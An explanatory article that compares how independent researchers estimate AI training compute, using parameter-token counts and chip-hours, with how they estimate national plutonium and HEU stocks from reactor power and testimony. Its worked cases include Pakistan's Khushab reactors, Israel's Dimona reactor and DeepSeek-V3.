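# Estimating AI training compute and fissile material stocks from public evidence

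## What the two estimates measure and who makes them

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Fissile material is material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and the two kinds that matter most for nuclear weapons are plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU). AI companies often don't disclose how much compute they used to train a model, and most nuclear-armed states keep secret how much fissile material they hold for their weapon programs. Independent researchers estimate both amounts from public evidence such as company statements, satellite images, technical papers and memoirs.

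Estimates of fissile material stocks go back several decades, and a few governments have since released official figures that can be used to check them. Estimates of training compute have a much shorter record. Comparing the two gives some idea of how much outsiders can work out when those who hold the information disclose little, and of how wrong outsiders can be.

### Training compute

Researchers count computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Our World in Data (2025) defines one FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers, the format computers use for numbers with fractional parts. Chip makers rate their products in FLOP per second. *Estimation*, the methods guide of Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP. It counts an operation on 16-bit numbers the same as one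 on more precise 32-bit numbers, although chips generally perform 16-bit operations faster.

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. In pretraining, the first phase, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training software then corrects the parameters so that later predictions improve. Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026), from the Italian newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore*, gives the usual shortcut for the total:

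C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed, including repeats. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: about two to make a prediction and about four to work backward through the model and find the corrections. A model with 100 billion parameters that processes a trillion tokens in training therefore needs about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. For models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only the active ones. After pretraining, developers train the model further to refine its behavior, which adds to the total.

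A second method estimates the figure from the hardware used. Large training runs occupy thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips for weeks or months. No run reaches the chips' full rated speed, because they spend part of their time waiting for memory and for data from one another. The share of rated speed that a run achieves is its utilization, typically 30 to 50% for large runs. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, since the hardware method usually requires a guess at utilization. For closed models, it may have to use the hardware method. Its figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is based on secondhand reports of the hardware and the training time.

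A figure for training compute normally covers the final training run, which produces the released model, and leaves out the experiments before it. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), most of the computation that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final runs. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, but that its development as a whole, including experiments, probably took more.

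### Fissile material

Natural uranium is more than 99% uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, and about 0.7% uranium-235, which can. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most modern plants do this by spinning a uranium gas in fast centrifuges. The slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts toward the wall, leaving the gas nearer the axis a little richer in uranium-235. That gas then passes to the next centrifuge, which enriches it further. Uranium counts as HEU once it reaches 20% uranium-235, and weapon-grade material is usually above 90%. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). Producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 93% takes roughly 200 SWU if the plant starts from natural uranium and leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in its waste.

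Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. Reactors make it when a nucleus of uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs a neutron and then decays, over some days, into plutonium-239. The operator must then dissolve the irradiated fuel and chemically separate the plutonium before it is ready for use in a weapon. The longer the fuel stays in the reactor, the more heavier plutonium isotopes build up in it. Plutonium-239 typically makes up more than 90% of weapon-grade plutonium and 50 to 60% of the plutonium in spent power-reactor fuel. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, regards even the plutonium from power reactors as usable in a first-generation weapon design.

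A bare tonnage thus leaves out quality, much as a bare count of FLOP does, but it sets an upper limit on the number of weapons. In its *Global Fissile Material Report 2010*, the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM) estimates that 300 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium is enough for over ten first-generation weapons. Each would need less than 30 kilograms, so a tonne would supply more than 33. Plutonium weapons need less material, and the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. IPFM noted that for the United States and Russia, an uncertainty of even 1% in the reconstructed stock would be equivalent to hundreds of warheads.

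Analysts also use estimates of fissile material to estimate the number of warheads. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts the global inventory at 12,187 warheads in January 2026, based partly on how much plutonium and HEU each state has probably produced.

### The estimators and their figures

Public estimates of fissile material stocks have the longer history. In the 1990s David Albright, Frans Berkhout and William Walker compiled country-by-country inventories of the world's plutonium and HEU in books that SIPRI published. IPFM, an independent group of arms-control and nonproliferation experts founded in January 2006, later took up the task. Its 2010 report was the first comprehensive public update of the earlier work. Princeton University has provided the panel's administrative and research support.

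IPFM now keeps country figures on its website and revises the totals yearly, and SIPRI prints them in its Yearbook. The figures are more than a year old when they appear there, so the 2026 Yearbook describes the start of 2025. At that date, according to IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks*, the world held about 1,240 tonnes of HEU that had not been through a reactor and about 570 tonnes of separated plutonium.

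About 1,100 tonnes of the HEU is in weapons or available for weapon programs, compared with only about 140 tonnes of the plutonium. Of that plutonium, Russia has about 88 tonnes, the United States 38.4, France about 6, the United Kingdom 3.2 and China about 3. Each of the other nuclear-armed states has less than one tonne. Most of the remaining plutonium comes from civilian programs, with British and French holdings the largest. IPFM's *Fissile material stocks*, a summary page for the same date, lists 565 tonnes of plutonium instead of 570. Both versions give 140 tonnes for weapons, so the whole difference is in the other plutonium.

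The weapon-material figures for the United States and the United Kingdom rest on official data, and most of the civilian plutonium figures rest on declarations that governments submit to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The others are non-governmental estimates, "often with large uncertainties," according to IPFM. States without nuclear weapons that belong to the Nonproliferation Treaty must declare all their nuclear material to the IAEA, but the agency keeps those declarations confidential. Outsiders therefore mainly have to estimate the material in the military programs of states that have published nothing comparable to the American and British data, above all Russia because of the size of its stock.

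The main public source for training compute is Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021. Its database covers more than 3,700 AI models from the 1950s onward, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. Here too, reported and estimated figures appear in one table. Our World in Data, which republishes the data, lists five sources for a compute figure: the developer's own report, a count of operations, the hardware and training time, the cost of the run, and the model's scores on standard tests. Epoch AI also attaches a confidence label to its entries.

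Epoch AI maintains separate databases of computing clusters, chip sales, chip owners, chip users and data centers, and it tracks the data centers through satellite images and building permits. It publishes far more often than the groups that estimate fissile material stocks. Its *Our latest work* lists ten items between November 4 and December 3, 2026, including several new estimates of computing capacity or spending.

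The largest figures go out of date quickly because training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI has described xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In October 2026, Info Data reported a newer estimate, which the *New York Times* drew from Epoch AI's data, of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is over 50 million times the computation used to train GPT-1 in 2018.

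### The shared calculation

Behind most of these numbers, nuclear or computational, stands one formula:

output = capacity × time × share of capacity used × yield per unit

The table applies it to three invented cases, with round numbers of a realistic size.

| | Plutonium from a reactor | Weapon-grade uranium from a centrifuge plant | Compute in a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 100 megawatts of heat | 10,000 SWU a year | 100,000 chips |
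| Time | 365 days | 1 year | 100 days (8.64 million seconds) |
| Share used | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Yield per unit | 0.9 grams per megawatt-day | 5 grams per SWU | 10¹⁵ FLOP per chip per second |
| Output | 26 kilograms | 40 kilograms | 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Sources sometimes give two of the factors already multiplied together. Nuclear engineers use megawatt-days, the heat from a reactor running at one megawatt for a day, and AI developers use chip-days. For example, OpenAI stated that training its image model ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single Nvidia V100 chip, or the equivalent spread over many chips. Epoch AI multiplied this by the chip's rated speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second, 86,400 seconds a day and an assumed utilization of 30% to get 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. It guessed both the utilization and the number format, which determines the rated speed.

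Because the factors multiply, their errors multiply too. A range factor describes the size of such errors. A range factor of 3 means the truth lies between a third of the central estimate and three times it. Suppose an analyst's estimate of each of the four factors has a range factor of 1.5. If all four are too high by that much, the answer is too high by a factor of 1.5⁴, or about 5.

Errors seldom line up so badly. When they are independent of one another, the combined range factor F follows from the separate ones, f₁ to f₄, by a rule that adds the squares of their logarithms:

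ln F = √[(ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + (ln f₃)² + (ln f₄)²]

Four factors of 1.5 then give about 2.3. Under this rule, the worst-known factor largely determines the combined uncertainty. One factor of 3 and three factors of 1.2 give about 3.1, so knowing the other three quantities perfectly would narrow the result only from 3.1 to 3.

Utilization is seldom the most uncertain factor in estimating the compute of a large training run. An analyst who assumes 40% when the true figure is between 30% and 50% is off by a third at most. The number of chips, their type and the length of the run can be much harder to determine, and companies tend to release these facts piecemeal. 吕 (2026), in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported from a briefing before the launch of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI had used more than 100,000 GPUs to pretrain the model. That figure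 gives a minimum for the number of chips, but not their type or the length of the run.

An estimate of a national plutonium stock is the sum of many such products, one for each reactor and year. Independent errors partly cancel in that sum, an advantage that an estimate for a single training run lacks. If ten reactors of equal output each have an independent error of 30%, the error in the total is under 10%. An error common to all ten, such as a wrong yield per megawatt-day, does not shrink.

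### A stock and an expenditure

Despite these similarities, the two estimates describe different kinds of things. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years and uranium-235 one of about 700 million years, so a state still has whatever it produced in the 1950s, except what it has exploded, burned in a reactor, diluted, sold or lost in waste. An inspector with access can weigh what is left, but outside inspectors see only part of it, and most of the world's HEU is under no international monitoring.

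To estimate the present stock from past production, an estimator subtracts all those removals, which increases the relative error. Suppose a state produced 100 tonnes, give or take 10, and has since used up 60, give or take 5. If the two errors are independent, it has 40 tonnes left, give or take 11, which is an uncertainty of 28%, compared with 10% for production.

Training compute is used up during the training run. Afterward, the chips go on to other work and only the model and whatever records the developer kept remain, so nobody can measure the compute directly. Someone with complete access to the model could count its parameters (N in the formula above) but could not read the number of training tokens (D) directly from the file.

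The closer counterpart of a fissile stock is the stock of AI chips. Chips are physical objects that last for years, and an inspector could in principle count them. Epoch AI adds up different types of chip in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. It estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI could use about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million, and Google DeepMind about 1.58 million. These figures include chips that a company uses but does not own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the computing capacity delivered worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China.

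The comparison is imperfect, though, because plutonium in one warhead is unavailable for another, whereas chips can be reused when a training run ends. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single site could complete more than 20 such runs every month. In this respect, chips are more like centrifuges than uranium. The number of chips limits how much training can happen in a month, but it is weak evidence of how much has already happened.

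The two stocks also change at very different speeds. World computing capacity from AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. World stocks of HEU and plutonium change by a few percent a year at most. A year-old total is therefore still nearly right for HEU and plutonium, but too low by a factor of about three for AI chips.

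## Output from running time: reactor heat and chip-hours

To apply the shared formula to a reactor or a training run, an outsider needs to know roughly how large the machine is and how long it ran. Both fields also have a calculation that starts from the material that went through the machine, which is uranium fuel for a reactor and text for a training run.

### From heat to plutonium

A reactor's heat comes from splitting nuclei, so a measurement of heat is in effect a count of fissions. One megawatt-day takes about 2.7 × 10²¹ fissions, which use up about one gram of uranium-235. Each fission releases about 2.5 neutrons. One of them has to split another nucleus to keep the chain reaction going. Others disappear into the coolant, the structure and the moderator (the graphite or heavy water that slows the neutrons down), or into uranium-235 that absorbs them without splitting. In a typical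 production reactor, between 0.8 and 0.9 neutrons per fission end up as an atom of plutonium that survives in the fuel. An atom of plutonium-239 weighs nearly the same as one of uranium-235, so each gram of split uranium leaves a little less than a gram of plutonium. The usual figure is 0.9 grams per megawatt-day:

plutonium in grams = thermal power in megawatts × days × share of full output × 0.9

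A 50-megawatt reactor that averages 70% of full output over a year therefore makes 50 × 365 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 11,500 grams (11.5 kilograms), of plutonium, nearly enough for two bombs of the Nagasaki type. The 50 megawatts is thermal power. A power station turns only about a third of its heat into electricity, so an analyst who mistakes an electrical rating for a thermal one will be wrong by about a factor of three.

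In 2010, IPFM also gave 11.5 kilograms a year as its upper figure for Pakistan's first production reactor, but it assumed 80% of full output and 0.78 grams per megawatt-day. Its running time is higher than the other estimate's and its yield is lower. These differences almost exactly cancel, so two estimates can give the same answer from different assumptions about how the reactor works.

The yield varies with reactor design. IPFM simulated several types and found the highest output per megawatt-day in the heavy-water design that France supplied to Israel, and the lowest in the Canadian NRX design, which India copied and Pakistan apparently did too. Yield also falls as burnup (the heat a tonne of fuel has produced by the time it is removed) rises, because some of the plutonium that builds up in the fuel splits or absorbs more neutrons. For the American reactors at Hanford, in Washington State,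 *Consistency Tests for the Declarations of U.S. Fissile-Material Production* (von Hippel, 2011) uses 0.9 grams per megawatt-day for weapon-grade plutonium and 0.7 for the lower grade that comes from longer irradiation. If a reactor makes only plutonium, an analyst who assumes 0.9 is therefore unlikely to be wrong by more than about 30%, but a wrong estimate of the reactor's power can cause a much larger error.

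### Power

Governments rarely publish the power of a production reactor, so analysts infer it from satellite photographs. Cooling equipment is usually the best guide, because a reactor that generates no electricity has to release all its heat into its surroundings and needs enough cooling to run at full power.

The first reactor at Khushab, Pakistan's plutonium production site in Punjab, has a row of eight fan-driven cooling cells about 58 meters long and 10 meters wide. Cochran's *What is the Size of Khushab II?* (2006) applied a Soviet rule from the late 1950s that such towers can shed at most 0.093 to 0.116 megawatts per square meter, which gives 54 to 67 megawatts for the row's 580 square meters. Cochran thought this consistent with a reactor in the 40-megawatt class, since cooling towers work less well in a climate as hot as Khushab's. The Institute for Science and International Security's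 *Analysis of IKONOS Imagery of the Plutonium Production Reactor at Khushab* put the towers' capacity at 50 to 100 megawatts.

Patton (2012), in *Combining Satellite Imagery and 3D Drawing Tools for Nonproliferation Analysis*, used the horizontal area of the Khushab cooling towers to set an upper bound on what the reactors could produce. Towers can probably give only an upper bound, because an operator may install more cooling than the reactor needs. Even that bound can become too low if the operator later improves the equipment inside the towers, where a satellite can't see it.

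Cooling towers go up late in construction. Until then, analysts may have to estimate a reactor's power from only the reactor building and its contents. In 2006 this led to public estimates for the second Khushab reactor that differed by more than a factor of ten.

### The second Khushab reactor

The dispute began on July 24, 2006, when David Albright and Paul Brannan of the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a research group in Washington, published *Commercial Satellite Imagery Suggests Pakistan is Building a Second, Much Larger Plutonium Production Reactor*. In a satellite image of the unfinished building, they saw a round metal object about 5 meters across, which they took to be the reactor vessel. From its diameter and standard values for heavy-water reactors, they estimated that the reactor could run at more than 1,000 megawatts, compared with about 50 for the first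 one. At full power for 220 days a year, it could make over 200 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium annually, enough for 40 to 50 weapons.

The multiplication is correct, since 1,000 × 220 × 0.9 gives 198 kilograms, but the result depends on the 1,000, which Albright and Brannan warned was uncertain without confirmation from Pakistan. They also noted that a reactor of that size might need 100 to 150 tonnes of heavy water, while the plant at Khushab made an estimated 13 tonnes a year. Filling the reactor from that plant alone would have taken 8 to 12 years, which counts against the 1,000 figure.

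US officials rejected the estimate within two weeks. According to press reports that Cochran cites, they considered the new reactor about as large as the existing one, and a State Department spokesman said it would be "over 10 times less capable" than ISIS had estimated. That would put it below about 100 megawatts.

Albright and Brannan (2006) defended their reading of the image in a reply dated August 4, *Further Discussion of the New, Large Khushab Reactor*. They argued that builders normally install the vessel before the shielding around it, and that earlier images showed metal rings piled outside the building, which workers then hoisted in and welded together. They also pointed to the production reactors at Savannah River, South Carolina, whose vessels were about the same size. Those reactors started in the 1950s at a rated power of about 300 megawatts, and within a decade their operators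 had raised it to over 2,000.

The comparison with Savannah River supports the claim that a 5-meter vessel can hold a very powerful reactor. But the same Savannah River vessels ran at powers that differed by a factor of about seven, so even correctly identifying and measuring the vessel would have left the reactor's power uncertain by about that factor.

Cochran, who directed the nuclear program of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, argued on September 8 that the ring in the image of Khushab was probably not the reactor vessel. In the NRX reactor, the vessel is 2.7 meters wide and stands inside a concrete shield with an inner diameter of about 5.3 meters. CIRUS, the Indian copy of NRX, has cast-iron shielding rings between 4.7 and 5.4 meters across, close to the size of the Khushab ring. All the heavy-water reactor vessels that Cochran examined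 were much thinner than that ring. They were also made in a factory or workshop, whereas workers had assembled the Khushab ring on site. Cochran estimated the reactor's power at 40 to 100 megawatts.

The two sides did agree that the size of the building was a poor guide to the reactor's power. Cochran found that the hall around one of the Savannah River reactors was probably smaller than that of India's 100-megawatt Dhruva reactor, although the Savannah River reactors reached more than 20 times Dhruva's power.

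Cochran also said that if Pakistan built another row of 8 to 16 small cooling cells, it would strongly suggest a reactor of 50 to 100 megawatts. A 1,000-megawatt reactor would need equipment such as two of the 30-meter towers found at large power stations. By 2010 the cooling equipment was in place. According to IPFM, the second reactor had eight cells nearly identical to those of the first, which suggested 40 to 50 megawatts. If that is right, the ISIS figure was at least 20 times too high, and the whole error came from the power term in the formula.

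Some doubt remains, though less than before. Defense News' *Fourth Pakistani Reactor Meets Long Term Goal* (2015) reported an estimate that the second, third and fourth reactors might each have at least double the power of the first. Mansoor Ahmed, an expert whom Defense News also consulted, called this speculation from photographs but conceded that satellite images might not reveal an increase. IPFM had raised another possibility, that the newer reactors use heavy water as coolant as well as moderator, which would let them make more plutonium at the same power with no change in their cooling towers. The tables that accompany Kristensen and Korda's chapter put Pakistan's plutonium stock at 0.62 tonnes at the start of 2025, give or take 0.21, an uncertainty of about a third.

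### Operating time

Steam over a cooling tower in a satellite image shows that the reactor was producing heat when the image was taken. *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel's Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020* (Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin, 2021) used an image from February 2021 to confirm that Israel's production reactor was still running, but noted that it was not necessarily running continuously or at full power. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Three Khushab Reactors Operational* (2016) similarly concluded from satellite images that at least three of the four reactors at Khushab were operating. A long series of images could show the share of days on which a reactor was hot, but would reveal little about its power level on those days.

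Indian officials published availability factors of about 70% for CIRUS and Dhruva, the country's two weapon-plutonium reactors. Availability is the share of time a reactor is able to run. The formula instead uses the capacity factor, which is the heat actually produced divided by the heat the reactor would produce at full power all year. Earlier analysts had assumed that the reactors ran at full power whenever they were available. IPFM found a few official statements that gave both availability and power, and these implied capacity factors of only 40 to 50%.

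IPFM therefore calculated the output at two capacity factors. At 65%, Dhruva would make 17.8 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year and CIRUS 7.1. At 40%, they would make 11 and 4.4. The estimates differ by a factor of 1.6 even though the reactors' rated power and design are public. Because the same assumption applies to every year of operation, an error in it doesn't average out over the decades.

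### Tritium at Savannah River and Dimona

Reactors can also make materials other than plutonium, most importantly tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases the yield of modern warheads. Half of it decays in about 12 years, so a state that relies on it has to keep making more. Operators produce it by putting lithium-6 into the reactor, where the lithium absorbs neutrons that could otherwise have turned uranium-238 into plutonium. An atom of plutonium-239 weighs about 80 times as much as an atom of tritium, so if the supply of neutrons is fixed, each gram of tritium produced reduces plutonium output by about 80 grams.

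Von Hippel could measure the effect because the United States has published both the heat output of its production reactors and the amount of plutonium they made. The first eight reactors at Hanford averaged about 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day through 1963. Savannah River averaged 0.57 grams from 1955 to 1984, a difference that Von Hippel attributes mainly to tritium production. An analyst who knew Savannah River's heat output but assumed 0.9 grams would have overestimated its plutonium by nearly 60%, at about 57 tonnes instead of the actual 36. Observing the cooling towers would not have helped the analyst find the mistake, since a reactor gives off the same heat whether its spare neutrons make plutonium or tritium.

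Analysts studying Israel's reactor at Dimona, in the Negev Desert, face this problem and also don't know the reactor's power level. Its specified power was about 24 to 26 megawatts, but in 1961 its director told two visiting American scientists that it had three cooling loops of 13 megawatts each, which implied about 40 megawatts. Most later information comes from Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Dimona from 1976 to 1985, who gave notes and photographs to the *Sunday Times* of London in 1986.

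Vanunu had worked in the plant that separated the plutonium, so his evidence concerned output, and analysts had to calculate the reactor's power from it. IPFM took an output of 36 kilograms a year from his account and assumed 270 days a year at full power and 0.96 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day. Dividing 36,000 grams by 270 and by 0.96 gives about 140 megawatts, several times the original power. IPFM treated this figure as a hypothetical maximum.

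Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin relied on a different detail in the same testimony, the flow of liquid through one unit of the plant. Vanunu had reported 0.17 to 0.18 grams of plutonium per liter, a normal flow of 20.9 liters an hour and a shutdown of four months a year. Over 242 operating days, that comes to 21 kilograms a year, which they rounded to 20. The higher figures came partly from the number of plutonium metal "buttons" that the plant cast each week. They suggest that some of those buttons may have contained old plutonium that Israel was recycling into new weapon designs.

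They then checked the result against the fuel. Vanunu's account implies that each kilogram of uranium contained 0.39 grams of plutonium when it left the reactor and that the operators replaced the fuel three times a year. To yield 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, each load had to weigh about 17 tonnes, twice what the original design could hold. Vanunu also described fuel rods two inches (5.1 centimeters) thick, compared with 3.56 centimeters in the original design, and rods that thick would bring the load to almost exactly 17 tonnes. The agreement makes 20 kilograms a year more believable, though all the numbers after 1961 come from one witness.

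Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin's reconstruction has the reactor's power rising from 39 megawatts in the 1960s to 71 in the early 1970s and 86 from about 1977. The last increase is entirely due to tritium production. Without it, they calculate a yield of 1.04 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day from fuel enriched slightly, to 0.95%. With lithium in the core to make tritium and fuel enriched to 1.5%, the yield drops to 0.86 grams, so the reactor needs 86 megawatts to make the 20 kilograms of plutonium it had made with 71. The cooling towers look the same in images from 1971 and 2021, which other analysts have cited as evidence against any large increase in power. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin reply that Israel could have replaced the equipment inside the towers or added another cooling system. They assume these upgrades were possible and say their results depend on this.

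They have almost no information about the years after 1986, except that the reactor still runs. If it kept making 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, it had produced 1,070 kilograms by the end of 2020, which they consider more than Israel is likely to have wanted. In their main scenario, the reactor's main purpose became tritium production from 1997 and plutonium output fell by half, for a total of 830 kilograms, give or take 100. Extending the same annual rates to the end of 2024 gives about 870 kilograms, or as much as 1,150 without tritium production, which are the figures in the tables with Kristensen and Korda's chapter. The difference of 280 kilograms comes from 28 years at 10 kilograms a year and is enough for 56 warheads at 5 kilograms each.

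The description "without tritium production" is a little misleading. In the study behind these numbers, the reactor has been making tritium since about 1977 even in the high scenario, and the change in 1997 is in how the operators use it. If they no longer needed the plutonium, they could leave the fuel in for much longer, which is calculated to cut plutonium output by 20 to 25%. The study uses 50% as a lower bound and calls it arbitrary. A reduction of 20 to 25% from 1997 would put the present stock at roughly 1,010 to 1,040 kilograms, above the published range of 770 to 970. The study also says that it cannot assign definitive error bars, so the "give or take 100" is best read as a rough spread of scenarios.

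### Compute from chip-hours

For a training run, the hardware method multiplies the same kinds of terms:

training compute = number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilization

The product of the first two terms is chip-time, and a developer that publishes it has supplied the figure that is hardest to estimate. OpenAI published it for ImageGPT, so the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP comes mainly from its guesses that utilization was 30% and that training used 16-bit numbers. At 50% utilization, the total would be 1.35 × 10²² FLOP. The number format could matter much more, because Nvidia rates the V100 at 125 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit work on its specialized matrix circuits but only about 16 trillion for ordinary 32-bit work. If OpenAI used the 32-bit mode, the same chip-days and utilization would give only 1 × 10²¹ FLOP, an eighth of Epoch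 AI's estimate.

Epoch AI considers 16-bit numbers likely for a large company in 2020, whereas models from before 2019 typically used 32-bit. Smaller projects are harder to judge. The paper on MedBERT, a medical language model, reports a week of training on one V100 but doesn't state the number format or whether the training used the matrix circuits. Epoch AI puts the resulting uncertainty at a factor of 4.

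Outsiders can set rough limits on the training time even if the developer hasn't disclosed it. Epoch AI found from 38 leading language models that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also estimates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because chips and training methods improve so quickly that a developer who starts later with better ones can overtake a longer run. That estimate has a wide interval, from about 6 to 14 months. If an analyst knows only that a run lasted between three and nine months, a guess of a little over five months is wrong by at most a factor of 1.7, which is less than the possible error from the number format.

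Evidence on utilization is limited, though estimates often rely on it. Only 22 models in Epoch AI's analysis of what has driven the growth of training compute had a utilization estimate, and among these it rose slightly, about 1.1-fold a year. In the same analysis, the number of chips per run grew about 1.7-fold a year, training time 1.5-fold and chip speed 1.4-fold. An analyst of AI models has to establish nearly every term again for each new model, whereas a nuclear analyst can often use one power estimate for decades of a reactor's operation.

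### Compute from parameters and text

The other method estimates the number of arithmetic operations used in training with the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. It requires no data about the hardware, just as the fuel calculation for Dimona estimated plutonium output from the amount of uranium and the plutonium in each kilogram, without using the reactor's power.

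The 6 is the number of arithmetic operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the chip does two operations: it multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. The backward pass takes four, with one multiplication and addition to calculate the correction to the parameter and another to pass the error back to the previous layer.

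Epoch AI tests the approach on the Transformer, the 2017 model whose design most current language models build on. Adding up the computation in its layers gives 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP for the forward pass on one token. Google trained it in 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens. Multiplying the FLOP per token by the number of tokens, and by three to include the backward pass, gives about 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

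With the model's reported 213 million parameters, the shortcut 6 × N × D gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is 38% too high. About 62 million of those parameters are in look-up tables that turn words into numbers, and looking up an entry takes no multiplication. Without them, the shortcut gives 6.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, within 3% of the detailed count. Look-up tables make up a much smaller share of today's large models, so this error has mostly disappeared. However, the shortcut gives too low a figure for models trained on very long documents, because models also compare each token with the tokens before it, and that work grows with the length of the text but isn't reflected in the parameter count.

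These errors are small, and an analyst who knows the model's design can correct them. The count doesn't require a guess about utilization or depend on the number format, and it excludes hours when the chips were idle or repeating work after a failure. But it requires N and D, and the developers of the largest closed models usually publish neither.

### DeepSeek-V3 by both methods

DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a good test because its technical report contains the data both methods need. The model has 671 billion parameters, but only about 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, or about 54 days on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips.

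The operation count is short:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using all 671 billion parameters instead would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high. So for a closed model with this kind of design, a rumored total parameter count is of little use without the active count.

In the hardware method, the chip-time is 2.664 million hours, or 9.6 × 10⁹ seconds. The next term is the chip's peak speed, which depends on numerical precision. The H800 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Most large models before V3 used 16-bit numbers for nearly all the heavy arithmetic. DeepSeek did most of it in 8 bits to save time and memory, but kept some sensitive parts of the model at higher precision.

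| Peak speed used | FLOP if the chips had always run at peak | Utilization that matches the operation count | Estimate if the analyst assumes 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit: 989 trillion per second | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 35% | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 8-bit: 1,979 trillion per second | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 17% | 7.6 × 10²⁴ |

An analyst who assumed the chips ran at a typical 40% of their 16-bit peak speed would come within about 15% of the operation count. One who read the report more carefully, noticed the 8-bit training and applied the same 40% to the 8-bit peak speed would be too high by a factor of 2.3. This is because the usual range of 30 to 50% comes mostly from models trained with 16-bit numbers. Switching to 8 bits doubles the theoretical speed of the arithmetic but not the speed at which the chips exchange data, so the chips reach a smaller share of their peak speed.

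A utilization figure is therefore of little use unless the reader knows which peak speed it refers to. V3's training run had a utilization of 35% or 17%, depending on the peak used. The Indian reactors' figures could mislead in a similar way, since the same reactors had an availability of 70% and a capacity factor of 40 to 50%. The problem was easy to spot for V3 because its operation count was available. For a closed model, an analyst might have only the chip-hours and would have to guess whether the developer used 8-bit numbers and how well that worked.

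### Reinforcement learning

Both methods work best for pretraining, in which the text already exists and the chips process it in large blocks. In reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to reason and carry out tasks, the model first generates the text itself by making many attempts at a problem. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the better ones more likely. The process then repeats with the adjusted model.

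The factor of 6 is too low when a model trains on text it generates. Generating a token takes a forward pass, or about two operations per active parameter, and training on that token takes about six more. If the developer trains on everything the model generates, the total is 8 × N for each token. If the model generates four attempts of equal length and the developer trains on only one, the total is 4 × 2 + 6, or 14 × N for each token used in training. Multiplying only the tokens used in training by six would then miss more than half of the computation. Some training methods also run a second, unchanged copy of the model over the text for comparison, which adds another forward pass. Developers seldom publish how many tokens their models generated during training, let alone how many they discarded.

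Chip-hours are a poor guide for a different reason: chips do much less arithmetic per hour when a model is writing than when it is learning. The model writes one token at a time, and for each step the chips have to read the active parameters from memory again. Although the software can work on many attempts at once, the arithmetic circuits are idle much of the time. Some chips also stand idle until the longest attempt is finished or a program has scored the answers. If a run spends three-quarters of its chip-hours writing, at 5% utilization, and the rest learning, at 40%, the average is about 14%, and an analyst who assumed 40% throughout would overestimate the compute almost threefold.

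The total also depends on what counts as training. Epoch AI includes pretraining in a model's training compute but records fine-tuning separately, and it largely follows developers' descriptions to tell the two apart. Two companies that did the same work could therefore end up with different totals if they described it differently.

None of this made much difference for DeepSeek-V3, because only about 5,000 of its 2.788 million chip-hours, or 0.2%, went to training after pretraining and a stage that extended the length of text the model could handle. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, depend far more on reinforcement learning. As reinforcement learning's share of the total grows, even an outsider who knows the parameters, pretraining tokens and chip-hours exactly will be left with a substantial range of estimates for training compute.

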